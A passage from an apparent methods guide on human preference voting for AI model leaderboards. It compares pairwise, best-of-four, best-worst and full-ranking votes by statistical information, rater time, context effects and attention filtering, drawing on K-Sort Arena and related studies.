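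The bias persists even when models are close. For four nearly equal models with Gaussian noise, best-mode votes make every gap look about 22 percent wider than pairwise votes do, so a 50-point lead appears as 61. The wider gaps don't change the models' order, but they matter on a leaderboard that combines both kinds of votes.

K-Sort Arena's pair-by-pair update rule has this problem under the platform's own assumptions. In that rule, Li and colleagues use a Gaussian win probability that is correct for pairs from full rankings but not for pairs from best-mode votes.

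Gaussian noise also changes how much information a vote carries. Four random draws from a standard bell curve, sorted from highest to lowest, average 1.03, 0.30, −0.30 and −1.03. For equally strong models, the information in a full ranking of four is proportional to the sum of the squares of these averages, 2.30. For a pairwise vote, there are two draws, which average 0.56 and −0.56, and the squares sum to 0.64. A full ranking therefore carries 2.30/0.64, or 3.6, times as much information as a pairwise vote.

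In best mode, the analyst can't tell the three losers apart, so each counts as their average, −0.34. The squares of the four values add up to 1.41, which makes the vote worth 2.2 pairwise votes instead of 1.5. A first place is stronger evidence of quality under Gaussian noise because luck less often puts one item far ahead of the rest.

K-Sort Arena counts a best-of-four vote as 3 pairwise votes and a ranking as 6. Both numbers are therefore too high, even under its own noise model. An evaluator who doesn't know the shape of the noise distribution should count a best-of-four vote as between 1.5 and 2.2 pairwise votes, and a ranking as a little under 4.

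For best-mode data, the remedy is to fit a probit model numerically. For rankings, equal-weight pairs are usually close enough. An analyst who wants the exact model can fit a rank-ordered probit, which doesn't assume IIA and allows the noise to be correlated across outputs. The cmroprobit command in the statistics package Stata fits this model and accepts tied ranks, although many ties make it slow.

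### Less reliable lower places

Economists have worried about the lower places in rankings since the 1980s. They use the Plackett-Luce formula, which they call rank-ordered logit, to estimate what people value in products. If the model is right, first choices alone should give the same estimates as whole rankings, apart from chance. According to Yan and Yoo, Chapman and Staelin found in 1982 that the estimates changed significantly with the number of places used.

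Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that the estimates often shrank steadily as they added lower places to the data, as if choices became noisier further down the ranking. Their model gives each place its own scale, a number that multiplies all the utilities for that place. A scale of 1 means raters choose as reliably as they do for first place, and 0 means they choose at random.

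Suppose the scale is 1 for the first choice among four outputs and one half for the second and third. Information depends on the square of the scale, so the later choices keep only a quarter of their value:

1.5 + 1.33 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 2.08 pairwise votes

The ranking loses almost half its value, falling from 3.83 pairwise votes to about 2.08. It is now worth 1.4 best-mode votes, compared with 2.56 when every choice is equally reliable. Most of the remaining value comes from the first two places. A top-2 ranking is worth 1.83 pairwise votes, and ordering the last two outputs adds only 0.25.

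A ranking is worth 2.08 pairwise votes only if the analyst knows the scales. An ordinary Plackett-Luce fit treats all three choices as equally reliable, which shrinks the gaps between closely matched models to about 70 percent of their true size. It also gives the unreliable choices too much weight, so the ranking is worth only about 1.9 pairwise votes.

The usual explanation is that people find it tiring or difficult to order things they don't like much. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, add that people differ in how many places in a ranking they can fill reliably. If some people can't rank all the options reliably, using the complete rankings can bias the estimates substantially. Their model estimates people's ability to rank along with their preferences, so it can use more places from those who rank well.

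Yan and Yoo show that the same pattern can appear even when people rank without error. In their simulations, each person has a definite value for every option and sorts the options by it. With three options and Gaussian noise, the estimated scale for the second choice was about 0.67 instead of 1. The standard test for inconsistent ranking rejected consistency in 78 percent of samples of 500 people, when it should have done so in 5 percent. With five options, the estimated scales for the second, third and fourth choices were 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63.

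An arena that finds a scale of 0.7 for second choices therefore can't conclude that its raters are getting tired, because the pattern may come from fitting a Gumbel model to Gaussian noise. In that case, discarding the lower places would waste good data. Yan and Yoo's results suggest that even a lower scale doesn't prove carelessness, since noise from a mixture of two bell curves brought the second-choice scale down to 0.46.

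Direct pairwise votes can distinguish between the two explanations. If raters order the lower places carelessly, win rates between low-ranked outputs will be closer to 50% in the rankings than in direct votes on the same outputs. If the noise is Gaussian and the raters are careful, the win rates from the rankings and the direct votes will agree.

### When a third output changes how people judge the first two

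The problems so far can arise even if each rater's opinion of an output doesn't depend on what else is on the screen. Psychologists have found context effects, in which an added option changes what people think of the others. For example, adding a decoy, which is an inferior version of one option, makes people choose the original more often in the attraction effect and less often in the repulsion effect.

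In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) tested both with pictures, so their experiments are unusually relevant to image arenas. Some participants chose between two pictured items, and others chose among the same two plus a decoy that resembled one of them, the target. The table shows the target's share of the choices between the original two items, excluding the few people who chose the decoy.

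| Items and decoy | Target's share with two items | Target's share with the decoy present | Shift in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olive oil: big bottle, less full decoy | 42.5% | 69.9% | +199 |
| Olive oil: small bottle, less full decoy | 57.5% | 80.1% | +189 |
| Logos: decoy with uneven letter spacing | 55.0% | 46.0% | −63 |
| Arrow signs: decoy with a distorted arrow | 40.3% | 31.5% | −67 |
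| Scarf fabrics: decoy with a similar look | 64.8% | 55.2% | −70 |

Brendl and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feature involved. People can see the amount of oil in a bottle as a magnitude, and a bottle looks fuller beside a less full one of the same size. Colour, shape and typeface have no such scale. The researchers suggest that people instead see the target and decoy as two examples of the same kind, so the decoy's flaw makes the target less appealing.

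Vote splitting can't explain the results for logos and signs, because only 1.5 percent and 0.2 percent, respectively, of those shown the decoy chose it. It could explain part of the result for scarves, where the researchers had to exclude 577 of 1,496 participants who preferred the decoy to the target in a follow-up question.

Other studies disagree about how common the attraction effect is. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce it, 11 of which gave reliable effects. Results were weaker for pictures and verbal descriptions. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports studies with 68 to 681 participants each in which no decoy helped its target and some hurt it.

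In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a robust attraction effect among 2,293 participants who chose between consumer goods described by numbers or graphs. The strength of the effect depended on the order of the options. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, concludes that attraction and two other context effects reliably shift people's choices between existing options.

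The disagreement is mostly about which way the odds move and in what settings. The logos and signs are the closest match to an image arena, because AI-made pictures also tend to differ in style, composition and visible flaws. A strong model could therefore lose votes when a weaker model with a similar style appears beside it. The average effect on a leaderboard should be smaller than 60 or 70 Elo points, because Brendl and colleagues designed their decoys to resemble the target, and random sets of four will only occasionally contain such a match. Attraction seems more likely where outputs differ in something people see as an amount, such as sharpness. Decoys did attract choices to their targets in another experiment by the same team, which used photo prints of different sizes and resolutions.

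Context effects would distort full rankings as well as best-mode votes. If a flawed response similar to B makes a rater like B less, B also drops below A in the ranking, and reweighting the pairs cannot correct this.

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) explains that under regularity, a weaker rule than IIA, adding an option can't raise any existing option's share of the vote. Votes still follow this rule when some outputs are near-copies, raters' tastes differ or their judgments contain Gaussian noise. If adding another output to the screen raises A's share of all votes by more than chance would explain, that is a clear sign of attraction, meaning that the new output has changed how people judge A.

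Some statistical models include context effects. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes an option's utility as a value of its own plus adjustments for each other option present and for pairs and larger groups of them. An arena with 35 models would need 1,190 of the simplest adjustments, one for the effect of each model on each other model. K-Sort Arena's 1,800 image votes are too few to estimate them with any precision. A platform can instead choose the sets at random, so that no model always appears beside the same rivals, and use pairwise votes to decide the order of closely ranked models.

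### Comparing K-wise votes with direct pairs

To check for these problems, an evaluator needs direct votes and K-wise votes on the same outputs:

1. Generate one output per model for each prompt and keep these outputs fixed.
2. Assign raters at random to see either A and B alone or all K outputs, with the same mix of prompts in both groups.
3. Calculate A's odds against B in each group. In best mode, divide A's wins by B's wins and ignore votes for other outputs. In rank mode, divide the number of rankings with A above B by the number with B above A.
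4. Take the natural logarithm of each of the two odds and subtract one from the other. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of 1/count over the four counts.

Using different raters for the two groups matters because someone who has just ranked four pictures will remember the order. If each rater casts many votes, the evaluator should compute the standard error by resampling raters.

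In the near-copy example, 300 direct votes might split 150 to 150, while 400 best-mode votes give A 200 wins and B 100. The log-odds differ by 0.69, with a standard error of √(1/150 + 1/150 + 1/200 + 1/100) = 0.17. The difference is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Smaller effects take more votes to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 60-point shift between two evenly matched models, an evaluator needs about 530 direct votes and either 530 rankings or 1,050 best-of-four votes. Best-of-four voting needs twice as many because C or D wins about half of the votes. It makes sense to test the pairs most at risk first, such as a model with a sibling on the leaderboard and its closest rival from another developer.

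The pattern of disagreement indicates the cause.

| Cause | Pairs from full rankings | Pairs from best-mode votes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies on the screen | Agree with direct votes | The copies do too badly against other models |
| Differences of taste | Agree | Models that divide opinion do too well |
| Gaussian noise | Agree | Gaps are too wide, especially between weak outputs |
| Less reliable lower places | Too close to even, especially for outputs near the bottom | Agree |
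| Context effects | Disagree, depending on the other outputs shown | Disagree, depending on the other outputs shown |

A platform that shows only K-wise sets can run a weaker version of the check without direct votes. In the version that *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes for AI judges, the evaluator shows A, B and C, then replaces C with D and sees whether the preference between A and B reverses. A and B keep their order on the screen so that a change of position can't cause the reversal. With human raters, a single reversal may be chance, so the evaluator should compare A's odds of beating B over many votes with C and many with D. This test can reveal near-copies and context effects, but not distortions that C and D cause equally.

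## Measuring rater time and attention

A K-wise vote saves work only if it takes less time than the pairwise votes it replaces. With four outputs, picking the best probably saves time on pictures but may waste time on long texts. Ranking all four can save time on both, but only if raters order the lower places carefully.

### The break-even rule

Let V be the number of pairwise-equivalent votes in one K-wise vote. The K-wise vote gives more information per hour if

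time for one K-wise vote < V × time for one pairwise vote

For four equally strong outputs, a best-of-four vote gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise votes (V = 1.5), and a full ranking gives as much as 3.83 (V = 3.83). If a pairwise vote takes 20 seconds, a best-of-four vote has to take less than 30 seconds, and a full ranking less than about 77 seconds, to give more information per second of rater time.

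The time for a vote has three parts:

time = F + K × v + d

F is the fixed overhead of writing or reading the prompt and waiting for the outputs. The rater needs v seconds to view each output and d seconds to decide and click. K-wise voting can save time because the rater spends F only once per vote. The wait is only roughly fixed because it lasts until the slowest model finishes, and the slowest of four models usually takes longer than the slowest of two.

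The table works through two cases, using illustrative rather than measured times. Both cases assume 20 seconds of overhead. Viewing an image takes 2.5 seconds, and reading a text of about 230 words takes 58 seconds at 240 words a minute.

| Vote (illustration) | Overhead | Viewing | Deciding and clicking | Total | Time relative to a pair | Pairwise-equivalent votes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
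| Images: pair | 20 s | 5 s | 2 s | 27 s | 1 | 133 |
| Images: best of four | 20 s | 10 s | 3 s | 33 s | 1.22 | 164 |
| Images: ranking of four | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s | 40 s | 1.48 | 345 |
| Long texts: pair | 20 s | 116 s | 5 s | 141 s | 1 | 26 |
| Long texts: best of four | 20 s | 232 s | 9 s | 261 s | 1.85 | 21 |
| Long texts: ranking of four | 20 s | 232 s | 38 s | 290 s | 2.06 | 48 |

With images, picking the best gives 23 percent more information per hour than pairwise voting, and ranking all gives 2.6 times as much as pairwise voting. With long texts, picking the best gives 19 percent less than pairwise voting, but ranking all still gives nearly twice as much.

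The results for texts could easily change under different assumptions. If the noise in raters' judgements is Gaussian and the analyst fits a model that allows for it, a best-of-four vote is worth about 2.2 pairwise votes, and best mode comes out 19 percent ahead. If raters choose the second and third places only half as reliably as the first, a ranking is worth about 1.9 pairwise votes in an ordinary fit. Ranking texts would then be slightly worse than comparing pairs, while ranking images would still be about 25 percent better.

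### How much overhead best mode needs

If deciding takes very little time, the rule for best mode becomes simple. Putting V = 2 × (1 − 1/K) into the break-even rule and rearranging gives

F > (K − 2) × v

Best mode is worthwhile only if the overhead is longer than the time needed to view the K−2 extra outputs. In the image case, the overhead is 20 seconds and viewing the two extra pictures takes 5. Reading the two extra answers in the text case takes 116 seconds, far longer than the 20 seconds of overhead.

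The same approximation gives the number of outputs that provides the most information per hour in best mode:

K = 1 + √(1 + F/v)

This is exactly 4 in the image case and about 2.2 in the text case, where an evaluator should therefore use pairs.

Full rankings can be more efficient than pairwise votes even without any overhead, because each extra output adds enough information to justify the time spent viewing it. The limits are raters' attention and the time they need to decide. In the text case, a ranking of four answers breaks even with pairwise votes at 540 seconds, which leaves raters almost five minutes to order the answers after reading them.

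Shortening the overhead favours pairs over best mode. K-Sort Arena saves time by offering ready-made prompts and, on its opening page, completed samples that need no new images. Suppose such shortcuts cut the overhead in the image case from 20 seconds to 2. A pair then takes 9 seconds and a best-of-four vote takes 15, or 1.67 times as long, so best mode does worse than pairs. A ranking takes 22 seconds, or 2.4 times as long as a pair, and still does better than pairs.

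### K-Sort Arena's timing study

Li and colleagues timed ten trained participants as they voted on two, four or six images. The prompts were about 20 or 120 tokens long, and the long ones came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts for image models. They separated the time participants spent reading the prompt from the time they spent voting on the images.

Li and colleagues conclude that the extra effort of judging four images instead of two "remains within an acceptable range". They also report that the relative difference in effort is smaller for long prompts, because participants spend more of their time reading.

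The effect of prompt length fits the time model, since a longer prompt adds to the overhead. At 240 words a minute, a 20-token prompt takes about 4 seconds to read and a 120-token prompt about 22. With the viewing and deciding times from the image illustration and no wait for outputs, a best-of-four vote takes 1.55 times as long as a pairwise vote for the short prompt and 1.21 times as long for the long one. The break-even point of 1.5 lies between these ratios, so prompt length could determine which form is better.

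Raters might not mind a vote that takes 60 percent longer, but in best mode it would give less information per hour than pairwise votes. Li and colleagues also don't say whether participants picked the best image or ranked them all, and the two modes have very different break-even points.

Ten trained people can't show how the public votes. If one visitor in ten clicked without looking at every image, a random group of ten would include no such person 35 percent of the time. Training also makes careless voting less likely. A rater who judges quickly and one who hardly looks can have the same voting times, so a timing study also needs some measure of accuracy.

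### Pairs and rankings in a study of AI images

In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) timed a task closer to what the public does on an image arena. They asked 21 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to choose AI-generated pictures of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama for a magazine cover, balancing realism against vivid colour. Each worker gave several kinds of feedback and later rated the mental effort on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning more effort.

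| Feedback | Mean time per action | Standard deviation | Mean effort rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a pair | 2.8 s | 1.4 s | 2.75 |
| Full ranking | 11.5 s | 12.3 s | 2.25 |
| Partial ranking | 16.7 s | 14.0 s | 3.00 |

A full ranking took 4.1 times as long as a choice from a pair. The ratio would be smaller in an arena because of the overhead. Adding 20 seconds to both times gives 22.8 and 31.5 seconds, a ratio of 1.4. An evaluator therefore needs to check what the times include before applying a ratio from one interface to another.

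Partial rankings took longer than full ones, even though raters had fewer images to order. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra time went into choosing which images to rank. A top-m ranking may therefore not be a quick compromise between best mode and rank mode. An interface where raters pick the best output and then the second best would avoid the separate selection step.

Workers rated full rankings as slightly less effort than pairwise votes, although each ranking took four times as long. Chen and colleagues tested the two formats only against their own new method, not against each other, so the difference in rated effort may be due to chance. Even so, effort ratings can't replace measuring the time raters take.

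Given the standard deviations, an evaluator needs to time about 100 pairwise choices but about 440 rankings to measure the mean time to within 10 percent, if the votes are independent. The mean matters more than the median because total rater hours depend on it. A few browser tabs left open can distort the mean, so the evaluator should set a maximum time before looking at the results.

### What deciding and clicking involve

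Raters spend part of their ranking time moving outputs around. Li, Sikdar and colleagues (2019), in *Minimizing Time-to-Rank*, studied how Mechanical Turk workers reorder a list by dragging. Most workers roughly followed one of two textbook sorting methods. They either found the best remaining item and moved it up, or took the next item and put it in its place among those already sorted. The time for each drag increased linearly with the number of positions the item moved.

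From a random starting order, ranking four outputs takes an average of 1.9 drags with either method, over a total of three positions. Ranking ten takes 7.1 drags over 22.5 positions. Going from four outputs to ten therefore multiplies the total drag distance by 7.5 but the information in the ranking by only 3.7.

Li, Sikdar and colleagues cut the average ranking time by up to 50 percent by having people start from a predicted order instead of a random one. They warn that the suggested order could sway people who haven't made up their minds. If an arena showed outputs in leaderboard order, it would count some undecided raters' rankings as support for the leaderboard. It should therefore start from a random order, even though ranking would take longer.

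Comparisons are much quicker when people already know the options. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports times from a 2015 vote in Boston on how to spend public money. Voters took a median of 61 seconds to approve four of ten projects, but 14 seconds to compare four pairs of projects by value for money, or 3.5 seconds per pair. The comparisons were probably quick because voters had already read about the projects on the official ballot.

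This favours tournaments like DesignArena's. In the image example, the tournament would take 47.5 seconds, made up of 30 seconds for overhead and viewing and 3.5 seconds for each of the five choices. That is only slightly longer than the 40 seconds for a ranking, and the rater never has to consider more than two pictures at once.

### Groups against pairs in a fixed time

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much feedback people gave in a fixed time. Ten people who work with reinforcement learning judged video clips of a simulated robot learning to hop forward. Each spent 21 minutes with a pairwise tool and 21 minutes with a groupwise tool, and the researchers varied the order. In the groupwise tool, the participant compares two groups of clips and says which is better. This differs from picking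 the best of K or ranking K outputs, but it also requires people to look at many outputs together.

Participants gave 86.7 percent more preferences with the groupwise tool than with the pairwise tool. Their error rate, measured against the task's true reward, was 10.8 percent with the groupwise tool and 12.8 percent with the pairwise one. They found the pairwise tool easier to use, and one of the most successful participants described the groupwise tool as "more cognitively demanding". Robots trained on the groupwise feedback scored 60.9 percent higher on average, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance because the sample was small.

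One judgement can produce several preferences, so counting preferences has the same weakness as counting implied pairs. The groupwise tool produces 86.7 percent more preferences, but it gives more information per hour only if each one carries at least 54 percent as much information as a pairwise preference.

The team's simulations suggest that a groupwise preference is worth less than a pairwise one. When an algorithm chose the comparisons and both methods gave the same number of preferences, groupwise feedback produced significantly worse robots. When the simulated user chose which groups to compare, using the true rewards, groupwise feedback did better on average than pairwise, but not significantly. Some of the tool's benefit for real users may therefore come from letting them choose what to compare, which an arena with anonymous outputs and its own matchmaking doesn't allow.

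### Machine translation's five-way rankings

Machine translation researchers used rankings on a large scale for years. In the annual WMT evaluation, raters ranked five systems' translations of the same sentence, with ties allowed. The organisers converted each ranking into ten implied pairs, but a ranking of five equally good translations is worth only 5.4 pairwise votes by the Fisher count.

*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar et al., 2011) found that raters agreed with one another less on longer sentences. A rater has to keep the source and five similar translations in mind, which becomes harder as the text gets longer. The problem would be much larger in a chatbot arena, where answers often run to several paragraphs.

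Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) compared five-way rankings with pairwise votes in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. As the Fisher count predicts, the rankings gave more accurate results for the same number of votes but less accurate results for the same number of implied pairs.

In 2017, WMT replaced its rankings with direct assessment, in which a rater scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. In a trial the year before, the two methods had put the systems in much the same order. Direct assessment measures how good a translation is, not only whether it is better than others. It also let the organisers check raters' attention by including deliberately damaged translations, which a careful rater should score lower than the originals. The change shows that a field with long experience of rankings preferred a simpler task with better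 quality control, but it doesn't show that rankings gave less information per hour.

### When raters turn down the task

Larger sets can also put people off voting at all. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins*, Marcus and colleagues (2011) paid Mechanical Turk workers to order 40 squares by size. The combined order was perfect whether workers ranked five or ten squares at a time, but they took up the ten-square task much more slowly. The researchers stopped a run with 20 squares at a time after several hours because workers weren't completing the tasks. A task can therefore be too unattractive to be practical even if the people who finish it are accurate.

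Public votes on city budgets give some evidence about volunteers. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) compares 121 such ballots and finds that only one design choice, knapsack voting, significantly predicted more abandoned ballots. In knapsack voting, the voter chooses a set of projects that fits within the budget. Voters spent more time on these ballots than on approval ballots, where they mark the projects they support, and were a little more likely to leave before finishing. The comparison is observational, since each city chose its own method, and cities may also have recruited voters differently.

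An unpaid arena may care more about information per visitor than per hour. If switching from pairs to best-of-four cuts completed votes by more than a third, the arena gets less information than before, even if the remaining visitors vote quickly. With full rankings, completed votes would have to fall by about 74 percent before the arena lost information. People who abandon long tasks may also have different tastes from those who finish, which would change whose preferences the leaderboard represents.

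### Outputs that raters don't view

The break-even rule assumes that raters look at every output. If a rater looks at only two of the four pictures, chosen at random, and picks the better one, the platform records a win over the other three, although the rater compared the winner with only one of them.

Between closely matched models, a 50-point lead then appears as about 33 points. The vote is worth only 0.67 pairwise votes because the analyst doesn't know which two pictures the rater looked at. If the platform logs this, the analyst can treat the vote as a comparison of those two pictures, worth one full pairwise vote.

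Logging is easiest when raters have to act to see an output. A platform can record whether they played each video, scrolled to the end of each text or enlarged each image. These records can show that a rater skipped something, but not that they paid attention to what was on the screen.

Screen position may also cause errors. Arena found that some voters favoured the answer on the left, and people faced with four outputs may favour the ones they see first. If the platform places outputs at random, this habit won't favour any model, but it still adds noise and makes the gaps between models look smaller. In 1,000 best-of-four votes without a position effect, each position should win about 250 times, and a position is very unlikely to win 300 times by chance.

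### Arbitrary lower places

A rater in rank mode may pick the best output carefully and then click the other ranks in any order to finish the vote. An analyst who fits the whole ranking would then estimate the gaps between close models at about 39 percent of their true size. The ranking would be worth 0.6 pairwise votes, compared with 1.5 if the analyst used only the first-place pick.

Screen positions can show whether raters pick the best of four outputs and then rank the other three in screen order without thinking. If the platform places outputs at random, raters who consider every place should rank those three in screen order about one time in six, or 167 times in 1,000 rankings. If it happens 250 times, about 100 of the rankings were probably made without thinking about the lower places.

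Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) found in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* that people readily give rankings that contain little information. They asked 720 Mechanical Turk workers to compare four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price. Depending on the format, workers named only the top item or ranked all four, and some also predicted how others would answer. The workers rated all the formats as about equally difficult.

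Yet the average ranking was about as far from the true order as a random one. Many of the workers couldn't answer the factual questions they were given, whereas an arena voter can see the pictures and only has to express a preference. Still, the result shows that people will complete a ranking, and say it is no harder than a single choice, even when they know almost nothing about the order.

The same study ended with an attention check in which workers again saw the four items from their last question and had to identify the one they had chosen or ranked first. A correct answer doubled their 50-cent payment, and just over 82 percent of workers passed. Some of them would have passed by guessing. If everyone who had forgotten guessed at random, about 76 percent remembered their answer. These workers had passed a tutorial and had good records on earlier tasks, so raters in an open arena might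 do worse.

### Fatigue

Ranking a set of long texts can tire raters because it takes more concentration, and pairwise voting can tire them because it involves many similar screens. One participant in the study by Kompatscher and colleagues called the pairwise tool "slightly boring and repetitive". An evaluator who compares only a few votes of each kind at the start of a session would miss both effects.

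Raters may vote faster as a session goes on because they are getting tired or because they have had practice. Participants in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments became more efficient with an unfamiliar tool over four trials. Repeating an earlier screen near the end of the session, with the outputs in new positions, helps to separate the two explanations. Faster votes suggest practice if they agree with the earlier ones and fatigue if they often contradict them.

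### K-Sort Eval's vote filter

A filter meant to remove careless votes from an arena can also remove real disagreement. *K-Sort Eval*, which uses K-Sort Arena's votes to check an AI judge, keeps a vote only if its order has a Spearman correlation above 0.75 with the leaderboard. This correlation ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Li and colleagues chose the threshold so that a tie or a swap between neighbours would pass but a wrong order among three models wouldn't.

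For four outputs without ties, only 4 of the 24 possible orders pass: the leaderboard order and the three that swap one pair of neighbours. A rater who ranks at random would pass one time in six, while a careful rater with an unusual opinion would fail every time.

Many votes from careful raters with ordinary opinions would fail too. Suppose models A, B, C and D have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the leaderboard has them in the right order, and raters follow the Plackett-Luce model. Then only 41 percent of rankings pass. The table shows how the gaps change if an analyst uses only those rankings.

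| Pair | Win rate in all rankings | Win rate after the filter | True gap in Elo points | Gap after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 57% | 72% | 50 | 168 |
| B over C | 60% | 76% | 70 | 199 |
| C over D | 67% | 84% | 120 | 287 |
| A over D | 80% | 100% | 241 | No limit |

If the four models were equally good, their order on the leaderboard would be due to chance, but each model would still beat the one below it in 75 percent of the remaining votes, which is a gap of 191 points. An analyst should therefore never use filtered votes to estimate scores or to show that raters agree with the leaderboard.

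The filter can also hide differences in taste. Suppose a model with a distinctive painted look is second among four on the leaderboard. Raters who love the style and put it first can pass the filter, because that swaps only two adjacent models. Raters who dislike it and put it last always fail, so the filtered data would make it look as if nobody strongly dislikes the model.

*K-Sort Eval*'s final dataset contains 500 of more than 1,800 image votes and 300 of more than 700 video votes. Li and colleagues also removed potentially harmful prompts, but they don't report how many votes each step removed. The filter is easier to defend here than it would be for a leaderboard, because clear examples help check whether an AI judge makes obvious mistakes. Some of the rejected votes were probably misclicks, but the filter can't distinguish those from considered opinions.

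The filter also affects how the AI judge scores new models. The judge ranks a new model's output together with the four existing ones. If its order for those four disagrees with the human vote, *K-Sort Eval* gives its judgement less weight. Because the human votes have already passed the filter, a judge that reflects a minority taste loses influence even when many real voters share that taste.

A fairer filter would test attention independently of which model won. A platform can repeat a screen or include an output for an unrelated prompt, which an attentive rater should rank last. If a rater fails several of these checks, the platform should drop all of that rater's votes, including those that agree with the leaderboard.

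## Choosing the vote form and testing it in a pilot

An evaluator who pays attentive raters to judge images should usually ask them to rank four outputs or to pick the best and worst of four. Pairwise votes are safer for long texts, unpaid visitors and decisions between two particular models. Picking only the best of four makes sense less often, mainly when outputs are quick to view and almost free to generate.

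The evaluator should first decide what the votes must show, then consider how long an output takes to judge, what it costs to generate and who the raters are. A pilot can test the chosen vote form before the evaluator spends most of the money.

### What the votes must show

An evaluator who wants to find the top model should spend most votes on the contenders. A first round of rankings can eliminate the weak models. Pairwise votes between the leaders can then separate them at least as well as the same number of best-mode votes. Best mode is the right choice for measuring how often people would keep each model's output when choosing one of four.

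According to Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, an evaluator needs about 2.63/δ² direct votes, not counting ties, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a win rate that differs from 50 percent by δ. A lead of 50 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of 57.1 percent, so detecting it takes about 515 votes. Detecting a lead of 20 points takes about 3,200.

Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, which is too few to determine how many votes a study needs. In Lee's example, a model wins 56 percent of 50 votes, which implies that the study needs 731 votes. But that win rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the true lead could be zero or twice the observed one. It is safer to plan for the smallest lead that would matter. If a study with fewer votes than the rule requires finds no difference, the evaluator should report that the study was too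 small, not that the models are equal.

For ordering a whole leaderboard or placing one new model, ranking all the outputs is better than picking the best one, because a ranking also shows how the losing outputs compare.

### Viewing time, generation costs and raters

Both best mode and rank mode can save rater time on images. On long texts, only rank mode is likely to save time, and only if raters order the lower-ranked items carefully.

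Best mode requires the most generation: for each pairwise-equivalent vote, an arena has to generate 2.7 outputs with best-of-four votes, 2 with pairs and about 1 with rankings of four. Suppose raters cost $20 an hour and take 27 seconds for a pair of images and 33 seconds for a best-of-four vote. Best mode is then cheaper than pairs only if generating an image costs less than about 4 cents. For video, where each clip can cost far more, the evaluator should choose between pairs and rankings.

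Showing the same outputs to several raters also saves money, but an unusually good or bad output then affects all of their votes. The analyst should therefore resample prompts as well as raters when computing error bars.

Paid raters can rank outputs if the platform checks their attention. Volunteers can leave at any time, so an open arena should start with pairwise votes, or with best mode for images, and test whether longer tasks make more of them leave.

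### Top-2 and best-worst votes

The top-2 vote and best-worst scaling, in which the rater picks the best and worst outputs, each ask for only two choices but recover most of the information in a ranking. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) points out that if A is best and D is worst among four outputs, the best-worst vote reveals the order of every pair except B and C, which is five of the six pairs.

The table gives the value of each vote form for four equally strong models. The first two value columns are for estimating all four models' strengths, and the last is for placing a new model among established ones under the Plackett-Luce model.

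| Vote on four outputs | Choices | Pairwise-equivalent votes, Plackett-Luce | Pairwise-equivalent votes, Gaussian noise | For one new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| Top two, in order | 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Best and worst | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Full ranking | 3 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Best-worst votes lose only 7 or 8 percent of the information in a full ranking, because the order of the two middle outputs adds little. Among two-choice votes, they work better than top-2 votes for a whole leaderboard or a new model. Top-2 votes are better if only the leading models matter, or if raters don't look carefully at the weak outputs.

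Most evidence on best-worst scaling comes from language researchers, who use it to score words and sentences. They often measure split-half reliability by dividing the votes in two at random, scoring the items from each half and correlating the two sets of scores. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) reports a reliability of 0.98 for scores of how positive or negative a term is, against 0.95 for rating scales with the same number of annotations. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30 percent of the annotations. The comparison doesn't include pairwise votes or full rankings.

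Results vary more on harder tasks. *SemRel2024* (2024) reports reliabilities from 0.64 to 0.96 across its datasets for judgements of how closely sentences are related in meaning. A single judgement could take more than a minute, partly because many of the items were about equally related.

People may also find it easier to pick the best than the worst, or the reverse. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), two pairs of human annotators agreed more on the worst text than on the best. Their kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.62 and 0.65 for the worst and 0.56 and 0.51 for the best. The researchers think their data probably caused the difference, so an arena should measure agreement on both picks itself.

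*SemRel2024* also repeats the common rule that about two best-worst votes per item are enough. For 20 models, that is 40 votes, which would leave each model's score with a standard error of about 0.5 logits, or 87 Elo points. The rule can work for words and sentences that differ widely, but it gives far too few votes to separate models of similar strength.

Analysts should not give equal weight to the five pairs implied by a best-worst vote on four models. If A, B, C and D have Plackett-Luce weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, fitting the pairs this way puts A's odds against D at 4.6 to 1 instead of the true 4 to 1. When A is picked as best and D as worst, the correct likelihood adds the Plackett-Luce probabilities of the two orders consistent with that vote, A-B-C-D and A-C-B-D. A common shortcut subtracts a model's worst picks from its best picks and divides by its number of appearances. This score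 is good enough for a quick check if all models face similar opponents, but it isn't in logits.

### A budget for 20 models

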